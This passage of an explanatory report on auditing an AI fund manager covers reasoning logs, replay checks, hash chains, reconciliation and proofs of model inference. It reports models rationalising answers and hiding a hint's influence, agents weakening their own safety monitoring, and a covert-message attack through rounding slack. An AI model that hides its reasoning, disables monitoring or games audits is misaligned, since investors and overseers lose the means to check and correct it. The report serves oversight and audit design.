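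An AI manager's logs may be unreliable because fluent text can be a rationalisation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Dhoot and colleagues saw rationalisation at one stage of training in the open model OLMo 3. After the model had learned from worked examples, it followed a simple hint in 19% of runs, often noting that the hint contradicted its own calculation. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed the hint in 15% of runs, but the share of those answers that hid the hint's influence rose from 43% to 57%, after a correction for chance. The model now tended to construct an argument for the planted answer and present it as its own. The study's results come from one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

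A fund could make the problem worse by rewarding good explanations. Davies and Bearman warn that training a model not to write certain things may teach it to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest using the errors they flagged to correct and train trading agents. That could improve the agents' decisions, or it could merely teach them to write reports that pass the audit. The fund should keep some tests of influence out of training.

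On balance, the fund should keep the logs because they are cheap to store and record the AI manager's stated reasons before anyone knows how the trade turns out. The auditor should treat the logs as leads to investigate.

### Is a human manager's memo any better?

Human managers' memos have the same weakness. A manager may decide to sell a bank's shares on a hunch, then collect evidence to satisfy the investment committee. The memo would match the trade and cite real facts without explaining the decision. The manager isn't necessarily lying, since people often don't know what swayed them.

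An auditor can question a human manager, as investigators questioned Coscia, but questioning an AI manager six months later is much less useful. Unless the fund stored the model's internal state, the model has no memory of 10:14 beyond the record it is given, so its answer is new text about that record. The auditor should keep this answer separate from the reasons the manager wrote at the time.

The AI manager has one advantage as a subject of investigation. Nobody can replay a human manager's decision without the credit warning.

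### Which checks could show influence?

Counterfactual replay is the most direct check, but several others can add evidence. Most come from research on reasoning in general, so a fund would first have to try them on its own AI manager.

| Check | What the auditor does | Result that counts against the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Replays the decision without the cited evidence | The manager sells just as often |
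| Early answer | Makes the manager decide before it writes any reasoning | The manager already sells just as often |
| Altered reasoning | Deletes or changes a step in the reasoning and lets the manager continue | The manager sells just as often |
| Rewording | Rewrites the reasoning in other words with the same meaning | The decision changes, so the exact wording may carry hidden information |
| Prediction | Uses the stated reason to predict decisions in new cases | The predictions are no better than without it |
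| Probe | Looks for signs of the decision in the model's internal calculations | The decision was settled before the reason appeared |

*Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) applies the removal check to models that imitate individual investors. It removes one of five groups of input at a time (the investor's profile, trading history, recent behaviour, portfolio or market conditions) and measures how much the prediction changes. If an explanation cites the portfolio but the prediction stays the same without it, the explanation may be plausible but is not faithful. People rate plausibility separately, because they cannot tell from the text which inputs influenced the prediction.

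An auditor could use the same method on the bank sale, but should also remove inputs that the manager did not cite, because otherwise the test would miss the stored note. If the warning and the note contain the same information, removing only one might change nothing, so the auditor should also remove both.

Like other replays, these checks need many runs, because both the decision and the explanation vary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes this point about faithfulness tests in general, and notes that asking for an explanation can affect a model's predictions. So if the manager had to explain its decision on the day of the sale, it should have to explain it in every replay.

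The auditor could use the fund's records for the prediction check. If the manager wrote that it cuts a bank holding after a credit warning, but did not do so after 45 of 50 such warnings, the stated rule is at best incomplete.

Interpretability methods study a model's internal calculations directly. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to distinguish reasoning it produced while solving a problem from reasoning it produced when told the answer and asked to justify it. For the bank sale, such a probe might indicate that the manager's reasoning resembled an after-the-fact justification. It would not identify the real cause of the sale, and a probe trained on exam questions might fail on trades. To test whether the internal signal influenced the decision, the auditor would also have to change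 the signal and see whether the decision changed.

A fund normally cannot probe a closed model, and the vendor may also withhold the full chain of thought for fear that rivals will train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders the raw reasoning, and some developers have already given it to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A public fund could ask for the same access for its auditor before signing a contract.

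## How can an auditor trust the records, and who should hold them?

Replaying the bank sale or testing the manager's reasons is worthwhile only if the record is reliable. Hashes can reveal changes made to it after the sale, and comparing it with other organisations' records can reveal events the fund never recorded. The record may also be intact and complete but wrong about the computation, for example because the vendor ran a cheaper model than the one it named. To detect that, the auditor needs a rerun, trusted hardware or a mathematical proof.

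### Detecting a changed record

The simplest protection is storage that prevents overwriting. US brokers that kept electronic records had to use this "write once, read many" format until the SEC (2022) added an alternative, which allows changes if the system can still re-create the original record. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), such a system must keep a time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion and, where applicable, the identity of the person responsible.

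If an employee tries to change "cut to 1%" to "cut to 2%" in the log, write-once storage rejects the change. An audit trail allows it but keeps both versions and records who made the change and when. An audit trail is easier to add to a working database, but both methods depend on whoever runs the storage. An administrator who could switch off the trail or replace the whole store could still change the record unnoticed.

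A hash chain makes such a change detectable, because the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it. The table uses a toy hash that anyone can check by hand. Starting from 10, each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of shares sold in millions, and keeps the last two digits. In the last column, someone has changed decision 412 from 20 million shares to 10 million.

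| Decision | Shares sold (millions) | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | 5 | 7 × 10 + 5 = 75 | 75 |
| 412 | 20, changed to 10 | 7 × 75 + 20 = 545, so 45 | 7 × 75 + 10 = 535, so 35 |
| 413 | 8 | 7 × 45 + 8 = 323, so 23 | 7 × 35 + 8 = 253, so 53 |

If the employee doesn't change the stored hashes, recalculating them gives 35 where the log has 45. But an employee who controls the whole log can also replace the later hashes, so that the chain is consistent and ends in 53. Only someone who received the original final hash, 23, before the change can tell that the log is false.

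The fund therefore has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as the auditor, at frequent intervals. If it sends one only at the close of trading each day, staff have most of the day to rewrite the 10:14 decision, whereas sending one every minute gives them at most a minute. A real hash is only 32 bytes long, and its design makes it infeasible to find a different entry with the same hash.

A hash can reveal a short entry, however. Someone who suspected that the fund was selling the bank's shares could hash "sell 1 million", "sell 2 million" and so on until one matched. Adding a random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

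To check one entry in a chain, the auditor has to recalculate every later hash up to the one the fund lodged. A Merkle tree is quicker. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. If A, B, C and D are the hashes of four entries:

root = hash(hash(A, B), hash(C, D))

To show that the third entry is in the tree, the fund hands over that entry, D and hash(A, B). The auditor calculates the root and compares it with the one the fund lodged. For a day with 2,000 decisions, 11 extra hashes are enough, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. So the fund can prove what it recorded about the bank sale without showing the auditor any other decision.

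None of this makes an entry true. If the fund logs a false reason at 10:14, the chain protects the false reason.

### Finding a missing record

Suppose the software runs the manager five times at 10:14 and logs only the last run. The hash chain will still verify, because it covers only what the software logged. If a separate program numbers each run before the manager starts, a missing run leaves a gap in the sequence. The log should also run on a system that the manager can't edit or switch off, because agents can interfere with monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

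Trades that the fund left out of its log still appear in records that other organisations keep, such as those of the custodian, the bank that holds the fund's shares. Comparing the log with these records is called reconciliation. The table shows an invented example for the bank sale.

| Source | Entry | Bank shares |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Holding before the sale | 30,000,000 |
| Fund's log | Sold under decision 412 | 20,000,000 |
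| Broker | Sold under order P1 | 20,000,000 |
| Calculation | Holding that should remain | 10,000,000 |
| Custodian | Holding after the sale settled | 9,000,000 |

The fund's and the broker's records agree, so an auditor who compared only those two would find nothing wrong. The custodian's figure shows that another million shares left the account. The fund may have sold them through a second broker without logging the decision, or lent them out. The auditor also has to compare the right dates, since US shares normally change hands one working day after the trade.

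If the auditor also doubts the broker, a regulator can help by comparing records from several organisations. The SEC lists exchanges' order-book feeds and the daily reports of clearing agencies, which process trades after execution, among the sources regulators have used. Someone would have to falsify all the compared records in the same way to avoid a mismatch.

Decisions not to trade are harder to check because no broker or custodian has a record of them. An auditor can partly check them against the model vendor's bill. If the manager makes 2,000 decisions a day with 40 model calls each, the fund should have logged 80,000 calls. A bill for 80,200 would leave 200 unexplained, enough for five decisions. Some might be failed calls, which is another reason to log retries. A fund that runs its own model gets no such bill, so it would need someone outside the trading team to count the calls.

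### Did the recorded model produce the recorded answer?

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a vendor could save money without telling its customers. It could use a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, drop part of the context, reduce the reasoning or return a cached answer to a similar question. The fund would log the reply and the name "Orion-2" as usual, and both its hash chain and its reconciliation would pass.

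**Trusted hardware** is a chip that can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of exactly which software it loaded, using a key from the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the software's hash with the version manifest. Nobody has to rerun the model, but the auditor has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. The chip must also resist side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Song adds that the method ties the fund to particular graphics chips and does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, two other kinds of AI chip.

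**Statistical checks.** With the TOPLOC method, the server stores a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it writes. A checker later runs the text through the claimed model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. In its tests, *TOPLOC* (2025) detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 0.65 megabytes if the manager wrote 80,000 tokens while deciding on the bank sale. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, used TOPLOC to check their work up to 100 times faster than they had produced it. Checking only a random selection reduced the work further, since nobody knew in advance which answers the checkers would pick.

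A related method, DiFR, reruns the model with the original random seed. Song points out that both methods work only if the checker has the weights, the full input and the seed, which a customer of a closed model never has. *TensorCommitments* (2026) makes a similar point about TOPLOC, whose checker also needs a lot of GPU memory. A fund that uses an open-weight model can meet these conditions. If the model is closed, the vendor would have to let the auditor run the check on the vendor's premises or accept an outside checker.

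Allowing for rounding differences also gives a dishonest operator room to hide things. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites an attack that uses this room to smuggle secret messages out in a model's answers. It proposes that the server report the batch size with each answer. Most other causes of variation, such as the chips and software, stay fixed while the server runs, so a checker who copies them and knows the batch size can require an exact match instead of making a statistical judgment. The checker needs the same setup because the same model, input and seed can give different outputs on different graphics chips (*Hawkeye*, 2026).

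An auditor without the model's weights can still compare a supplier's answers with those of a deployment it trusts, but such a test can't check which model the supplier was running on the day of the bank sale. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses at most a few hundred output tokens per audit. It also considers suppliers that recognise published test prompts and send only those to the real model, so the auditor should keep the prompts secret and change them.

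With cryptographic proofs, the vendor first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a short code that ties it to those weights without listing them. It can later prove that the committed model produced a particular answer from a particular prompt, and the auditor can check the proof without the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one such system and compares it with Anthropic's FlashProve. Song's FlashProve-Next comes from a different developer, despite its name.

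| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a proof covers | The whole answer, including random draws | By default, one token, which must be the likeliest | A random sample of the computation |
| Model the vendor must run | A version that uses only whole numbers | A version that uses only whole numbers | Its normal model |
| Does it hide the weights? | No | Yes | Designed to, but not yet proved for the fastest version |
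| Size of a model tested | 32 billion weights | 401 billion weights | 0.6 billion weights |
| Reported speed on one graphics chip | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 111 tokens a second | 450 seconds for one proof |
| Size of a proof | About 141 megabytes | About 19 megabytes | About 8 megabytes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The fund's model calls are much longer, at about 200,000 tokens on average, while Solberg's longest test used 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds. At that length, about half the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens and half with its square. A call 12.2 times as long would therefore take roughly:

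199 × 12.2 + 199 × 12.2² ≈ 32,000 seconds, or about 9 hours

At the same hourly price, proving all 40 calls behind the bank sale would cost about $900, if the system could handle such long texts. That is a small sum for an inquiry into a $1 billion sale. Proving all 2,000 decisions made in a day would cost about $1.8 million, so the auditor would have to choose which ones to prove. With a system like Sable, the vendor can wait to compute proofs until the auditor has chosen, provided it published the commitment beforehand and the inputs and seeds survive.

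The bigger difficulty is that Sable proves what a whole-number version of the model did. In Solberg's test, that version's most likely next token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so such a version may be good enough to trade with. But the fund would have to trade with it from the start, because a proof made with it afterwards would be about a different model from the one that made the trades.

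Sable is also least useful for closed models, where auditors need it most. An auditor who has the weights of an open model can rerun the whole-number version for about a fortieth of the cost of a proof. An auditor of a closed model can't do this and has to rely on proofs, but Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would leak the model's weights. A fund that made 80,000 calls a day and proved every one would reach that number in six hours. FlashProve avoids the leak but does not check random draws, and the bank sale depended on one.

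Song's system lets the vendor run its normal model, and in tests on five models it wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest computation. The proof covers only a random sample of the work. If a share σ of the blocks is bad, the chance that a sample of k blocks includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the blocks are bad, a sample of 105 has about a 2 in 10³² chance of missing them all. But the default settings give no guarantee below that level, so a vendor could skip almost half the computation, or replace almost half the tokens, and still pass. This is a sensible way to catch a vendor that switches to a cheaper model, but it doesn't protect against someone who changes a single token. Changing "2" to "1" in "reduce the bank to 2%" would double the sale. Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system does not try to prevent. Tightening the limit to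 10% would make each proof take 6.6 times as much work and could still miss a one-token change.

A valid proof can also prove the wrong statement. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves a random selection of a model's layers, treats whether anyone could prove a false statement separately from whether the statement describes the intended model. Someone has to keep a register that specifies the tokenizer, the sampling rule and the software version, much like the version manifest.

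The fund could run the manager 20 times, keep the answer it liked, and obtain a valid proof of that answer. To prevent this, someone other than the fund has to supply the random seed. Sable derives the seed from a number that the client provides. For a public fund, the auditor could provide a secret number each morning, which the software could combine with the decision number. A second run of decision 412 would then draw the same random numbers as the first.

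### Should an auditor see the source code?

Access to a trading program can be as contentious as its accuracy. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that firms trading by algorithm keep their source code in a repository. According to JD Supra, CFTC staff could have obtained the code without a vote of the commissioners. After objections, the CFTC (2016) narrowed the proposal to an estimated 120 large firms, which would keep source code, records of changes and system logs for five years. Staff would need a subpoena or a "special call" to obtain the code, and the commissioners would have to approve either one.

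Supporters argued that investigators needed the code to understand a disruptive event. FIA (2016), a report on the proposal by the futures industry's trade group, quotes the argument that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". Better Markets said reconstructing a manipulative algorithm from market data alone was an "impossible task". Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, said a special call would only give the agency the same tools it already had for people who traded without algorithms.

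Opponents called source code valuable property that hackers might steal from government computers. Many wanted the agency to get access only by subpoena, which they saw as a safeguard against overreach. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who voted against the revised plan, compared the special call to an unconstitutional taking of property without due process. Others doubted that the agency could understand the code, or that the code alone would explain a fault.

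The opponents won in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), in which the commissioners voted three to two to drop the whole proposal and ruled out making firms hand over source code without a subpoena. One dissenter, Rostin Behnam, objected that a dispute over a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. He had a point about record-keeping, because the dispute was over who could see the records, and even the hedge funds' trade association had supported a duty to preserve source code and a history of changes.

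The argument about usefulness matters more for an AI manager. KCG, the successor to Knight Capital, said at a public meeting that it would investigate a trading fault by first searching the log files for bad data or a misfired control, and only then asking a developer to go through the code. Code is even less informative when the system uses a language model, because the model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. The auditor of the bank sale should ask for the code around the model, especially the risk checks, but the decision record is likely to explain more. The CFTC's definition of source code at least included settings and parameters, which the employee at Two Sigma changed without touching the program.

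### What could leak, and who would profit?

Every extra person with access to the records could leak them. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* (Randall, 2026) describes a July 2026 report by the SEC's internal watchdog. An SEC employee opened the files of an active investigation from home, without permission, and let her adult son look at them while she was out of the room. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. Prosecutors declined to bring charges.

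The American Securities Association (ASA), a brokers' group that opposes the CAT, treated the incident as proof that the CAT is unsafe. The employee had used a different system, the SEC's case files, so the incident is weak evidence about the CAT's defences, though it does show that data can leak without hacking. More generally, the group points out that the CAT must support at least 3,000 simultaneous users, and the SEC's removal of customers' names reduces the harm from a leak but not the number of people who could cause one. In a letter to the US Treasury, the ASA also called the CAT a significant cybersecurity vulnerability and pointed to the threat from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic.

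Leaking an unfinished order would cost the fund the most. If someone learned at 10:14 that the fund was about to sell $1 billion of the bank's shares, sold first, and lowered the fund's average price by 0.5%, citizens would lose $5 million. Lawrence Billimek leaked this kind of information to Alan Williams for six years. The auditor therefore shouldn't have a live view of the fund's plans. A hash lodged at 10:14 makes any later change to the record detectable, so the auditor can wait to read the contents until the last child order has traded.

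The manager's prompts and notes remain sensitive for much longer. Anyone who had them and could use the same model could run their own counterfactual replays. They might find that a credit warning makes the manager sell in 75% of runs, and then sell before it does whenever a warning appears. They could also publish a false warning to make it sell. A stolen memo from a human manager would be far less useful, because the thief could not use it to run repeated tests of how that person would react.

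Vendors also have secrets to protect. Song's list includes the weights, the model's design, hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning. Even a vendor's failure to produce a proof can reveal something about the hidden computation, if that computation affects when failures occur. The vendor's need for secrecy is another reason to settle the auditor's access in the contract.

### What do public auditors ask for?

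Public audit offices have published guidance on auditing machine learning. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring. It asks agencies to catalogue the model and other components with their settings, and to document monitoring results and any corrections. For the bank sale, the version manifest would serve as the catalogue, and the log of staff interventions would document part of the monitoring.

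The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, a white paper for public auditors. They want documentation good enough for someone else to reproduce a model, and they expect auditors to have the skills to examine code and data themselves.

Both documents predate AI managers that trade through tools, and they mainly cover how an agency builds and monitors a model. An auditor who followed them closely would learn much about how the fund tested its manager in the spring, but would still need the decision record to find out what the manager read at 10:14. The audit office also needs staff who can run a replay, because without them a complete record is of little use.

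### Who should hold the records?

| Holder | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | It already has the records and protects its own trading plans | It can delay, withhold or delete them |
| The auditor | It can investigate without asking the fund | It becomes a target for thieves and has to judge records that it keeps itself |
| A third party | It gains little from changing the records | It can leak them, fail or go out of business, and the fund probably pays it |

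Rules for US brokers combine some of these. A broker keeps its own electronic records, but either an outside party or a senior executive must promise to hand them over to regulators. If the records are stored with a cloud provider, the provider can sign a more limited promise not to obstruct an inspection. The SEC allows this only if the broker can access the records without the provider's help, including help decrypting them. A public fund's auditor should likewise insist on access that doesn't depend on the fund's suppliers.

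These rules rely on a promise from a senior executive, which is their weak point as a model for a public fund because the executive may have approved the decision under investigation. The fund should keep a working copy of the records, send an encrypted copy to a third party that cannot read it, and send the hashes to the auditor.

The auditor should not be able to open the encrypted copy alone, because one careless employee could then leak it, but it also shouldn't need the fund's consent. Secret sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, solves this by splitting the key. Suppose the key is 42. The fund picks a line that starts at 42 and rises by 5 at each step:

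y = 42 + 5x

The fund keeps the point at x = 1, which is 47, and gives the auditor the point at x = 2, which is 52, and a court the point at x = 3, which is 57. Any two points determine the line, so the auditor and the court can recover the key, 42, if the fund refuses to cooperate. One point is not enough, because lines through it can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that reveals nothing about the key.

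The fund could still encrypt a false or empty file and send it with a matching hash. The auditor should therefore open a few randomly chosen records every month, once the trades are complete, and compare them with the broker's and custodian's records.
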